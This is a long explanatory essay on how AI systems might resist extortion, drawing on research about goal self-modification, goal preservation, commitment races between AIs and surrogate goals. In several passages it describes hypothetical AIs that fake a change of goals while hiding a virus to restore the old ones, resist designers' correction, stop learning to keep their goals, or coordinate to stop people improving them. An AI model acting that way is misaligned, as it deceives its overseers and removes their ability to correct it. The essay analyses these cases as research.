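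At first the AI cares only about making paperclips. When its programmers become afraid of it, it rewrites its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, because it would make no more paperclips if they switched it off. It later adds the flourishing of humanity to its goals, to reassure everyone else. Then it starts to worry about blackmail, since anyone who could credibly threaten to kill many people or destroy many paperclips could force it to change its goals again, this time for the worse. It therefore gives itself an enormous penalty for giving in to blackmail, in a way that convinces potential blackmailers the penalty is real.

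### Why changing a goal can serve it

Miller and colleagues argue that when an AI changes its own goals, this can have effects that no other act would have, because other agents may respond to the goals themselves. This is their reply to the objection that an AI that wants paperclips has no need to make refusal one of its goals, since it can simply refuse whenever refusing leads to more paperclips.

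Suppose Bob is an AI that cares only about money and follows CDT, so he would pay Alice if she threatened him. He rewrites his goals so that he counts giving in as a further loss of $20,000. Paying her $1,000 would then be as bad as losing $21,000, so he would rather refuse and lose $10,000. If Alice can read his new goals, she leaves him alone. He never incurs the penalty and keeps $10,000 instead of $9,000, so the change was worthwhile even by his original goals. It would still be worthwhile as long as there were less than a 10% chance that she would threaten him anyway and press the button.

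An AI should make refusing extortion one of its goals only if it expects the change to advance its old goals. Miller and colleagues think this will usually require that the AI cares how others treat it and that those others can at least partly observe its goals. The AI could show them its code, or a group of AIs could let a program inspect them and reveal only their goals.

Once AIs can do this, a decision not to do it also reveals something. Miller and colleagues argue that if everyone could cast a spell that visibly forced them to tell the truth, people would distrust anyone who didn't cast it. By the same reasoning, an extorter might assume that an AI with no visible penalty for giving in will pay. An AI's record of past refusals would deter her less than a human's would, because the AI could have rewritten itself since.

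The size of the penalty matters too. If Alice could do $50,000 worth of damage, Bob would pay her despite the penalty. An enormous penalty would solve this but could distort his other decisions. If he counted giving in as a loss of $1 billion, he would spend almost $1 million to reduce the chance of ever giving in by a tenth of a percentage point, perhaps by avoiding anyone who might threaten him.

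Even an enormous penalty may not stop someone who claims to be able to do astronomical harm. In Pascal's mugging, the victim thinks the claim is almost certainly false but pays because even a tiny chance of such harm outweighs the price. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might stop caring about very unlikely events when someone uses them to threaten it.

The AI also has to specify what counts as giving in. Miller and colleagues compare a negotiator who won't settle for less than $80 out of $100, one who asks for $50, and a barista who won't sell a latte for less than $3.95. If Bob's penalty covered all three, it would stop him from buying coffee. He might also want to be able to bribe some enemies to side with him against the others. An AI that learned the norm from people could at least draw on many human judgments of such cases, even if they conflict.

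### After the AI becomes powerful

The AI in the story eventually becomes powerful enough to impose its will on humanity. With its original goals, it would turn everyone into paperclips, but it doesn't, because its goals really have changed and it now cares about people. The penalty for giving in to extortion, which the AI also added to its goals, should last for the same reason. The AI added it to deter blackmailers, and there may be none left, but it now counts giving in as bad in itself and wouldn't want to become a system that might do it.

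An AI that became dominant very quickly would have no reason to add the penalty, because it would never have to worry about how others treated it. Two equally powerful AIs could therefore differ in whether they refuse extortion, only because one was vulnerable for longer while gaining power.

The original AI would have done even better by convincing everyone that its goals had changed while keeping a way to restore the old ones. Miller and colleagues imagine it hiding a virus near its own code to change its goals back after some time. The changed AI doesn't want this to happen, so it spends considerable computing power searching for such a virus. It can't trust its memory of not having made one, because its earlier self might have given it false memories. It briefly considers destroying itself to prevent the change, but decides that the risk is too low to justify it.

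Bob's ideal virus would delete the penalty as soon as Alice threatened him. He would look like a refuser until then, and afterwards he would pay and save $9,000. But if Alice suspects this, the penalty may no longer protect him. To deter her, he has to convince her that the chance of a hidden virus is below her one-third threshold. This could be difficult, because showing her his code doesn't prove that he has hidden nothing elsewhere.

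### When refusal is already a value

An AI that learned from people to value refusing for its own sake doesn't need to add a penalty for giving in, and it may be better protected than an AI that adds one later. A CDT agent has no reason to add a penalty to deter extorters who rely on an older copy of its code. But if the agent valued refusing from the start, those extorters will find that value in the copy, and they will leave the agent alone if they expect it to keep the value.

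Gandhi turned down the pill because he judged it by the values he already had. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification for the same reason. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI whose goals take up too much storage, or one that deters attackers by adding a desire to take revenge even when doing so harms it.

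Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a version of this argument. In their model, an AI chooses at every step both how to act and what goals or policy to have at the next step. Suppose it evaluates the future by the sum

*u*(*h*₁) + *γu*(*h*₂) + *γ*²*u*(*h*₃) + …

where *h*ₖ is everything that has happened up to step *k*, *u* measures how good that is, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. If *u* always stands for the AI's present goals, and the AI foresees how changing itself would change its behaviour, it will make only changes that are harmless by those goals.

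The proof starts with an AI that acts optimally by its original goals. Some possible successors would act worse after some possible observation, for instance by paying an extorter when those goals favour refusing. The AI gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so choosing such a successor would lower the expected sum, and the AI chooses a different one. Its next version therefore also acts optimally by the original goals, and the same reasoning applies to every later version. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an AI changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues also allow changes that are neither better nor worse, so the AI could rewrite its norm to run faster.

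An AI behaves very differently if it evaluates each future step by the goals it will have at that step. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing AI that finds a command for setting its own goals and gives itself a goal that every possible outcome satisfies. Such an AI might replace its norm against giving in to extortion with a norm it could never violate. Another AI might use its present goals but not foresee that changing itself will change its behaviour. It would be indifferent to such changes, so it might delete the norm by accident.

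The theorem also requires that the AI's goals place no value on the changes themselves and that its observations don't depend on them. The second assumption excludes cases where someone reads the AI's goals and reacts to them, as Alice does. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the story about the paperclip maker, and it doesn't guarantee that a refusal norm will last when others reward the AI for dropping it. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain who can scan the AI's goals and threatens to destroy everything it values unless it changes them. An AI that values refusing extortion has a reason to resist him, but that value gives it no reason to resist a potential ally who merely declines to work with it unless it becomes more accommodating.

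Protecting the norm can also prevent the AI from improving it. Everitt and colleagues point out that if an AI's goals change as it learns, it will have an incentive to stop learning in order to preserve its present goals. It would also resist designers who tried to correct it. An AI that was still learning what people regard as extortion might therefore settle permanently on an early, crude version of the norm.

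### Trusting a successor's reasoning

Everitt and colleagues assume that the AI knows what each change would do to it. Knowing this is much harder if the change makes the AI more intelligent, because it can't predict every decision of a system that reasons better than it does. If it wants a successor that never gives in to extortion, it therefore needs general grounds for trusting that successor.

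In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that act only when they can prove that an action meets some standard. They called the subject "tiling agents" because a property should repeat from one version of the agent to the next, like tiles on a floor. The obstacle is Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that reasons in such a system therefore can't prove in general that a successor using the same system will be right whenever it proves that an action is acceptable. The AI could trust a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation would have to use a weaker system than the one before.

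Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch proofs that updateless agents would not strictly prefer to modify themselves if the problem is fair in roughly the sense that Yudkowsky and Soares use for FDT. The proof is simple for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, but such an agent makes all its decisions at the start, so it never has to trust a later one.

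An agent that chooses its response to each situation separately does have to trust its later decisions, and it can get stuck giving in. Suppose an extorter will leave it alone only if it would refuse to give in to threats to its money and also to threats to its reputation. If it expects to give in to one kind of threat, refusing the other achieves nothing, so it may give in to both and have a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues assume that such traps don't occur. Their most detailed proof also covers only changes to a single response, and it requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

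### Whether it would want to improve itself

If an AI can't be sure that a more capable successor will share its values, it might prefer not to create one. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AIs have much the same reasons as people to fear improved AIs. He imagines an AI that learned to value bending metal into paperclips because its training rewarded it for making them. If it trains a successor with the same rewards, the successor may discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting instead. The successor would be better at earning those rewards, but it wouldn't share the original AI's values.

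The refusal norm could change in the same way. An AI might value never giving in to extortion, while a successor trained on the same examples might value looking tough or keeping its money. The original couldn't copy its norm into the successor if it didn't know which of its billions of parameters encoded the norm. It also couldn't count on undoing a mistake, because, as Salib points out, the successor would want to keep its new goals.

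Salib thinks an AI will probably be able to understand this danger before it can improve itself, and to improve itself before it can ensure that its successors share its goals. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, at least if AIs get to decide. If he is right, a human-level AI might keep its refusal norm by declining to become a superintelligence.

The argument is weaker for improvements that don't involve retraining. An AI could run on faster hardware with the same goals, although Salib thinks even a large increase in speed might change its priorities. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, predicts that AIs will improve themselves if they can, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. It suggests that an AI might learn to edit its own parameters or design a successor that is easier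 to understand.

An AI's reluctance may also matter little if people improve it anyway. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that AI systems will soon make up the vast majority of the workforce at the leading American AI companies. Salib acknowledges that competition may drive people to keep improving AIs, and suggests that AIs might cooperate to stop them. But if some AIs refuse to improve themselves for fear of losing their values and others don't care, the others will get ahead. The first superintelligence might then descend from systems that did little to preserve any norm.

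### Which dispositions are values

All these arguments assume that the AI has definite goals. A trained system may tend to refuse even if nothing in it determines whether refusing is a value, a policy or a habit. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and express them as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. An AI that did this would have to decide whether to include refusal and how much weight to give it. Its existing goals couldn't fully guide that decision, because it would still be working out what they are.

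Its past behaviour might not settle the matter either. Salib describes an AI that learned to open chests with keys in an environment with always more chests than keys. When there were later twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, although the extra ones were useless. Until then, nobody could have told from its behaviour whether it valued opening chests or collecting keys. Similarly, an AI that has always refused extortion might value refusing, or it might value protecting others from extorters. These values would lead to different choices if giving in to one extorter were the best way to protect everyone else.

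An AI could learn that its norm against giving in to extortion came from training and still keep it. People know that evolution gave them a desire for food because it helped their ancestors reproduce, but they still want to eat. An AI that already valued refusing could view its training the same way. An AI that was unsure whether it valued refusing might instead treat the norm's origin as a reason to leave it out of its goals.

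### When values conflict

An AI can value refusing and still give in. Suppose it considers giving in as bad as 100 deaths. It will refuse an extorter who threatens to kill 50 people, but give in to one who threatens to kill 1,000. Its norm is the same in both cases, but the second threat outweighs it. If the AI preserves its goals, it also preserves the weight it gives to refusing, so an extorter who can read the goals knows how much harm to threaten.

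Compromises with other agents could also reduce the weight an AI's goals give to refusal. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. To trust each other, both adopt goals that value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, under their shared goals, the additional thumbtacks are worth more than all the paperclips they will lose. The AI that began by wanting paperclips has agreed to hate them, and it accepted each change voluntarily.

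The AI could have protected itself by adding a rule against any further change that its original goals would not favour, but its ally would then have had less reason to trust it. A strong enough refusal norm might also have made it resist the threat of war. However, an AI could bargain away that norm too. It might give the norm less weight in one compromise, then find that a later agreement mattered more to it than the weakened norm.

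Fierce competition might have the opposite effect. Miller and colleagues think that if many AIs were struggling to survive and couldn't agree to limit their rivalry, they might replace nearly all their original goals with ones that led rivals to act in their favour. Visible reluctance to give in would help with this, so some form of refusal could outlast most of an AI's other values. The surviving form would be the one that worked best against rivals, and it might not resemble the human norm.

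### Punishing extorters when nobody is left to deter

A desire to punish extorters could outlast its usefulness. An AI might add the desire for revenge that Omohundro describes to its goals while it was vulnerable, or learn it from people, whose anger can commit them to retaliating. If the AI later became too powerful for anyone to threaten, punishing past extorters would no longer deter anybody. But it would still prefer a future in which they were punished, so it would have no reason to delete the desire unless punishing them interfered with something it valued more.

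The effects of a desire for revenge also depend on its form. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could protect itself from Pascal's mugging by placing a positive value on taking revenge. If Bob valued punishing an extorter at $3,000 and each attempt cost him only $1,000, he would be glad when people threatened him and might even provoke them. If he instead counted each unpunished extorter as a loss, he would prefer that nobody tried to extort him. An AI designing its own desire for revenge could choose this second, safer form and make it lapse once there was nobody left to deter. An AI that had learned the desire from people might enjoy revenge as some of them do, and might see no reason to change, given its own values.

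## Two AIs with different ideas of bullying

An AI that has made refusing extortion one of its goals still needs an idea of what counts as extortion. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution as its standard. Many years later they meet, learn about each other, and fight an all-out war.

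Neither AI wanted to extort anyone. Each had a norm against giving in, and each had made sure that it would keep the norm.

### Two standards of fairness

Both solutions are ways to divide what two parties can gain by agreeing. The Nash solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the best outcome in which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

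One AI, Nan, uses the Nash solution, and the other, Kay, uses Kalai-Smorodinsky. They have found ten units of energy, and neither gets any unless they agree on how to split it. Kay could use all ten units, but Nan has equipment for only five.

If Kay gets *x* and Nan gets 10 − *x*, the product of their gains is *x*(10 − *x*). The Nash solution maximizes this product, so it gives them five each, which is the most Nan can use. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, Kay should get twice as much as Nan, because Kay could gain at most 10 and Nan at most 5. That gives Kay about 6.7 and Nan about 3.3, which is two thirds of the maximum for each.

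Nan demands 5 units and Kay demands 6.7, and each thinks the other is bullying her. Their demands add up to 11.7, but there are only ten units.

Each standard has a sensible rationale. The limit on Nan's equipment rules out only divisions that give her more than half. An equal split is still possible, so the Nash solution does not change. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, Nan's share falls because her best possible outcome is now worse than Kay's. Mathematicians have shown that each solution follows from a short list of plausible conditions, but the lists differ on whether such a limit should affect the split. A superintelligence could fully understand both proofs and still not know which list to adopt.

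How badly the standards clash depends on how much Nan could use:

| Most Nan could use | Nash solution (Kay, Nan) | Kalai-Smorodinsky (Kay, Nan) | Kay's and Nan's demands together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 5, 5 | 5.6, 4.4 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 5, 5 | 6.7, 3.3 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 8, 2 | 8.3, 1.7 | 10.3 |

The standards agree when both could use everything, so someone who tested the two AIs only on symmetrical cases would think they had the same idea of fairness. The difference would also be harmless if Kay were the one with limited equipment, because Nan would then ask for 5 and Kay for 3.3, leaving 1.7 units to share.

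If Kay and Nan only rejected divisions they thought unfair, they would lose the ten units but wouldn't fight. They go to war because they have also committed to punishing each other. By Nan's standard, Kay is extorting her by threatening to punish her unless she accepts less than five, and Kay can make the same complaint about Nan.

### Why they would bind themselves so early

Kay and Nan could have avoided this by thinking for longer before they rewrote themselves, but Kokotajlo argues that they would have had a reason not to. His argument is about agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's past malice produced the options they face. An agent like this will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats itself, unless it expects this to damage its reputation too much.

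When two such agents meet, they enter a commitment race, in which each gains by committing first, before it learns what the other has done. In Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver's best response is then to swerve.

An agent's position in such a race depends on what it knows when it binds itself, not on clock time. It can fall behind just by thinking, because predicting what a rival would probably do is one way of learning about the rival's commitments. The agents would all benefit from learning more before they committed, but each benefits from committing earlier, so they may make their most important commitments when they know very little.

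Kokotajlo gives several reasons why ruinous fights, which are fairly rare among people, might be more common among AIs. An AI can make a devastating commitment by changing its code, whereas people can't choose to become vengeful for life. AIs may also find it easier to make their threats credible, and some may be hard to retaliate against. As a toddler, one of his friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks us to imagine how badly this would have gone if she had been able to commit to it.

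A commitment can influence only someone who finds out about it. One commenter suggested that a driver in Chicken could put on a blindfold, so that the other driver would gain nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. If both wore blindfolds, neither would have a reason to throw it out. Kokotajlo answered that they could still crash if each put on a blindfold believing that the other probably hadn't. He also thought that blindfolds would help less with acausal threats, which rely on prediction rather than messages.

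### The threatener can use the same argument

The updateless argument for refusing is that Bob should choose his policy without letting Alice's threat influence it, so that she has to adjust to him. But Alice could equally decide to threaten Bob, and to press the button if he refuses, whatever his policy is, in which case he would have to adjust to her.

| | Alice adjusts to Bob's policy | Alice threatens whatever his policy is |
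|---|---|---|
| **Bob adjusts to Alice's policy** | Depends on who settles first | Bob pays: Alice has $11,000, Bob $9,000 |
| **Bob refuses whatever her policy is** | No threat: $10,000 each | Alice presses the button: she has $9,500, Bob nothing |

The symmetry objection to the claim that updateless reasoning prevents threats is that Bob's reason to refuse unconditionally is also a reason for Alice to threaten unconditionally. If both act on it, she carries out the threat.

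The amounts at stake favour Alice. Threatening Bob unconditionally is worthwhile for her if she thinks the chance that he will adjust is above her usual threshold of one third. Refusing unconditionally is better for Bob only if he is more than 90% sure that she will adjust, because he keeps $10,000 if she does and loses everything if she doesn't, whereas adjusting guarantees him at least $9,000.

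Bob could instead follow the updateless policy's exception and give in to people who would have threatened him whatever he did, but Alice would then have a reason to become one of them. Samin advises not rewarding people for deliberately becoming inflexible. This is meant to remove Alice's reason, but she can also resolve not to let the advice influence her.

Researchers who raise the symmetry objection accept that something might break the symmetry. For example, targets could cooperate, as the copies of a widely used AI might do by all refusing to give in. But other differences could favour threateners, and nobody has shown which would matter more.

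### Different beliefs lead to different commitments

Martín Soto, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 that making superintelligences updateless would not be enough to prevent commitment races. Updateless agents judge policies by their prior beliefs, so agents with different priors can adopt conflicting policies.

Suppose Alice's prior gives an even chance that a target like Bob will adjust to her. She expects to gain $250 on average by threatening him unconditionally, so she binds herself to do it. Bob's prior gives a 95% chance that a threatener like Alice will adjust to him. He expects to keep $9,500 on average by refusing unconditionally, more than the $9,000 he would keep by giving in, so he binds himself too. When they meet, Bob refuses and Alice presses the button.

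Neither Alice nor Bob has made a mistake in reasoning. If they reviewed their policies afterwards, each would still judge their own policy best by the prior they used to choose it. Bob's refusal and Alice's threat are both reflectively stable, which is why she carries out the threat.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent should never fear learning something, because it responds to new information in whatever way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the agent must still decide in advance which information to let its actions depend on. If Bob lets his actions depend on Alice's commitments, he can avoid a hopeless fight, but she can use this to manipulate him.

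Bob would still face this problem if he learned everything first and then chose which facts to use. Either his way of choosing depends on the facts, in which case Alice can still influence it through what he learns about her, or it doesn't, and he is deciding in ignorance again.

Greater intelligence may not help either. A more intelligent system will find it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy, because smarter agents are better at finding ways both to coordinate and to get a little more for themselves. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences could easily reach efficient agreements without falling into commitment races.

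It is also unclear whether competition would eliminate agents that commit too early. An agent that commits based only on its prior beliefs may gain a lot from a few opponents and then suffer ruinous losses against another, but one that always adjusts to its opponents may lose most of its resources to agents that don't.

### Revising a commitment

An early commitment may be bad because the agent failed to think of something. Nan, for example, might never have considered that someone could honestly measure fairness by another formula. Under the approach proposed in *Open-minded updatelessness*, an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the outset. It then follows the policy it should have committed itself to, as far as its past actions still allow. A closed-minded agent keeps its old policy whatever it discovers.

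The proposal's main example is a game of Chicken in which one driver predicts the other perfectly and moves first. Bob, the driver being predicted, plans to go straight whatever happens, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. Instead, she goes straight. It then occurs to Bob for the first time that some drivers are crazy and go straight whatever he does.

With Samin's payoffs for Chicken, if Bob's policy is always to go straight, he gets 5 against an ordinary predictor and −100 against a crazy one. If his policy is to swerve when she goes straight, he gets −1 against both. Let *c* be the probability he should originally have given to her being crazy. Swerving is the better policy when 5(1 − *c*) − 100*c* < −1, or *c* is above about 6%, so he swerves if he decides that *c* should have been 10%.

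An ordinary predictor who foresees this can go straight on purpose, so that Bob thinks of crazy drivers and swerves. He then gets −1 against someone who would have swerved if he had been closed-minded. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that no agent can always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. It favours following that policy and accepting that others will sometimes exploit the agent.

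A simple human rule of never giving in works like Bob's closed-minded policy, which protects him from the trick but makes him crash into every driver who really is crazy. An open-minded AI would probably replace the rule with a narrower one. But it might prefer to become closed-minded if other agents could predict a fixed policy more easily, because its refusals would then deter them better.

Open-mindedness might also have helped Nan. When she discovered Kay's standard, she could have considered what exceptions she would have made if she had known about it earlier. For instance, she could have spared anyone who would apply the same formula if their positions were reversed. Kay would pass this test, because she would have asked for only 3.3 if she had been the one with limited equipment, while a bully who wanted as much as possible would fail. This would work only if Nan could check what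 Kay would have done and Kay were just as flexible.

### Whether a superintelligence would solve the problem

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to others' commitments. He would follow the graded rule, so nobody would gain by binding themselves to an unfair demand. Under this rule, Nan would accept Kay's proposed division a little less than three times in four. She would get about 2.5 units on average, and there would be no war.

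Critics replied that the other player could do something similar one level up, punishing you according to how far your idea of a fair division is from their own. That would give you a reason to adopt their standard. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently intelligent agents would not reward anyone for trying to be one level more sophisticated. The critics thought this refusal was itself a standard of fairness, and saw no reason to expect every superintelligence to share it.

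Kokotajlo agreed that agents who deserved to be called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he was less confident about the AIs that people will build. An AI might start with causal decision theory, or pick up a simple way of bargaining from its surroundings. By the time it could change itself into something more sophisticated, it might already be in a commitment race. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he didn't know how to solve the underlying problem, and said he had only described what a solution would need to look like.

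*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligences would not need to hurry. Each could think as long as it liked, provided it committed before examining the other's commitment. It could also choose a commitment that would do limited damage if the two were incompatible.

Suppose that two AIs each commit themselves to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, and then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own falls short of 51%. Each share *s* then settles where

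*s* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *s*),

which gives 47%. Their demands overlapped by two points, and they have lost six points of the pie between them. The extra punishment is there because otherwise an AI could demand 70% at no risk, in the hope of meeting someone who asked for only 30%.

This rule would work less well for Kay and Nan. Kay demands 66.7% of the energy and Nan demands 50%, so their demands overlap by 16.7 points. Applying the same punishments leaves Kay with a third of the energy and Nan with a sixth, and they destroy the other half. That is much better than all-out war, but each would have got more by accepting the other's terms.

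The essay's author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. An AI could add an exception to its commitment and yield to anyone who had made themselves completely inflexible before they could know about the exception. Because the exception doesn't apply to anyone who is influenced by it, adding it seems to have no downside. But if many AIs add it, those that committed early, without knowing about it, will win, and the race to commit first may start again. A causal reasoner makes much the same exception for blackmailers who have its old code.

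Other proposals are meant to slow the race down. In one, commitments become binding only after a compulsory delay, at the end of which each party can withdraw its own in response to what the others have done. An AI could also wait until it understands bargaining better before thinking about what hostile agents might commit to. Some researchers would leave the choice of bargaining strategy to later AIs and concentrate on safe Pareto improvements, which would make a failure to agree less harmful for everyone.

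### Norms that distant agents could share

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, thinks that people worry too much about deals and threats between pairs of agents who can only model each other. He thinks an agent in that position would do better to ask which norms very many distant civilisations could accept. It could do this without simulating them, because each could reason about what the others would conclude about the same question. Mathematical results on self-referential proofs suggest that this reasoning need not go on for ever. Critch compares it to what moral philosophers have long done.

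His main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a garden, a computer firewall or a national border. Requiring people to get your consent before entering your home seems more widely acceptable than requiring them to follow each season's fashions. He suggests that civilisations might similarly agree not to interfere in one another's regions without consent, and might also refuse certain kinds of trade.

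A norm of respecting boundaries would count against Alice, because she threatens to destroy something on Bob's side of a boundary. If many agents upheld it, Bob would be following a general practice by refusing her, not just making a private bet on how she would respond. The norm would help Kay and Nan less, because they found the energy outside both their territories. It might forbid them to attack each other over the energy, but it wouldn't determine how to divide it.

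Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey these norms. People often treat one another badly despite having thought about morality for thousands of years. One commenter added that a more powerful agent may have less to gain from cooperating, although it could rarely be sure that no other agent was more powerful. An AI that learned respect for boundaries from people might therefore have a norm it would not have found by itself.

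### Trusting inherited commitments

When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself. He explained in an online discussion that he already had built-in commitments that had served his ancestors well, and that for the time being he trusted these more than an attempt to turn himself into something else.

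Someone objected that an updateless person doesn't need to commit early. When a threat arrives, they can work out what they would have committed to beforehand if they had been as intelligent as they are now. Kokotajlo replied that it is hard to say what this imagined earlier self should know. If it knows that threats are likely, it may decide to give in, and others will bully it, but if it knows too little, it may make commitments that look stupid in retrospect. An agent with an inherited norm doesn't need to imagine this earlier self.

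An AI could use Kokotajlo's reasoning to defend a norm it had learned from people. It would have the norm before it knew anything about its rivals, so it would not need to rush to adopt one. Extorters who expected to meet many agents with such norms would also have less reason to commit to threats. People have tried many ideas of fairness over the centuries, including in dealings between cultures, which gives the AI some evidence about which ones work.

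But this evidence comes from human conditions. Wei Dai pointed out that many future threats will be unlike anything in human history, and that people aren't especially good at resisting even familiar ones. Governments quite often negotiate with terrorists, for example. Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, but kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. This example seems to support law enforcement more strongly than it supports trusting the norm.

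People also can't bind themselves completely. Someone who has sworn never to give in may relent once a quarrel does too much harm, and this weakness may be part of what helped our ancestors. An AI that wrote the norm permanently into its code would lose that protection. Even so, people sometimes get stuck as Kay and Nan do. One commenter knew of several groups, all trying hard to be rational, that ended up punishing each other because they had coordinated on slightly different principles.

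Kokotajlo's remark is therefore a better argument against making irreversible changes too early than for keeping any particular norm permanently. It would apply less and less as an AI came to understand bargaining better than its human teachers.

Kokotajlo also distinguished being exploited from being harmed. If Bob never gives in to threats, nobody can profit by threatening him, but someone who has already committed to carrying out her threat may still ruin him. Suppose 100 people like Bob each face someone like Alice, and all refuse to pay. If 90 of the threateners adjust to the refusals but ten have already committed, those ten press their buttons and destroy $100,000, the same amount the 100 targets would have lost by paying $1,000 each. If 20 had committed, refusing would cost the targets twice as much as paying, but targets who valued refusing highly enough for its own sake would still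 not want to change their policy.

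## Redirecting threats instead of refusing them

If Bob refuses a threatener who has already committed to carrying out her threat, he loses everything he owns, whereas he would lose nothing if she had threatened something harmless. A surrogate goal is an extra goal meant to redirect threats toward something harmless. An agent with a surrogate goal takes threats against that goal as seriously as threats against what the agent really cares about, but suffers no real harm if someone thwarts it.

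According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post a year later, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extorter can then threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill her. She may still hand over her money, but if she refuses, she survives.

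### Alice burns her own money

Suppose Bob changes his goals so that if Alice burns $500 of her own money because he refused a demand, he minds it as much as losing his $10,000. Pressing the button would cost her the same $500, so she can threaten to burn the money instead.

| | Bob yields | Bob refuses and Alice follows through |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens to press the button** | Alice has $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice has $9,500, Bob nothing |
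| **Alice threatens to burn $500** | Alice has $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice has $9,500, Bob $10,000 |

If Bob yields half the time and Alice always threatens him, he averages $4,500 when she uses the button and $9,500 when she burns money, while she averages $10,250 either way. She still profits only if he yields more than a third of the time, so the surrogate goal doesn't make threats less attractive.

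A surrogate goal helps when one side refuses a threat and the other carries it out, as happens when both have committed themselves too early. It would be useless if Bob always paid, and a reputation for refusing would serve him better if it deterred Alice altogether.

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal, unlike a commitment never to give in, doesn't harm Alice. Bob also doesn't have to work out whether she is likely to threaten him, which he would have to do if he offered her a fixed sum not to.

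### Getting Alice to choose the harmless threat

If Bob minds both threats equally, Alice has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money and might threaten to press the button anyway. Bob could become a little less likely to give in to the button threat, but that would change how he responds to anyone who ignores his surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence. Or he could care slightly more about the surrogate goal, so that a threat to burn $499 works as well as a threat to press the button for $500.

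Getting this balance right is difficult when Alice knows things that Bob doesn't. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considers threateners who privately know how much a threat would damage their reputation. Suppose destroying Bob's money would cost Alice $300 in lost business on top of the $500. She would then use the button only if he yielded more than 44% of the time, but threatening to burn $500 would be profitable if he yielded more than a third of the time. If he yields 40% of the time, his surrogate goal attracts a threat that she would not otherwise have made.

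Alice must also believe that Bob really has the surrogate goal. If she doesn't, she threatens his money as before, and he is no worse off than without the goal. But once Bob has adopted the goal, he has a reason to hide it, since people who know about it can use it against him. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the goal before adopting it, or building an AI with the goal from the start.

The surrogate goal shouldn't affect Bob's behaviour when nobody is threatening him. If he minded every burned banknote, he would waste time on fire prevention. Baumann proposes a goal that becomes active only in response to a threat. Bob then has to distinguish threats from offers of trade, which requires him to choose a baseline after all.

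### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) generalizes the idea. In the paper, each player has a trusted representative play a game for them but doesn't know how the representatives will play. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as under the original instructions.

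In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. If both send armies to claim it, they fight a war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries could instead tell their representatives to send only their leaders to claim the desert, and to treat rival claims as being as bad as war, even though they would really give each country 1. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one, because otherwise an armed country could invade.

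If the representatives choose as they would have with armies, only war is replaced, and every other result is worth what it was before. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that the presence of such options doesn't affect their choice. They also assume that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way.

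This arrangement doesn't specify who should get the desert, so the countries don't have to agree on what would be fair. Likewise, Kay and Nan could keep demanding 6.7 and 5 units of energy. They would only need to agree that, if neither backed down, they would simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting.

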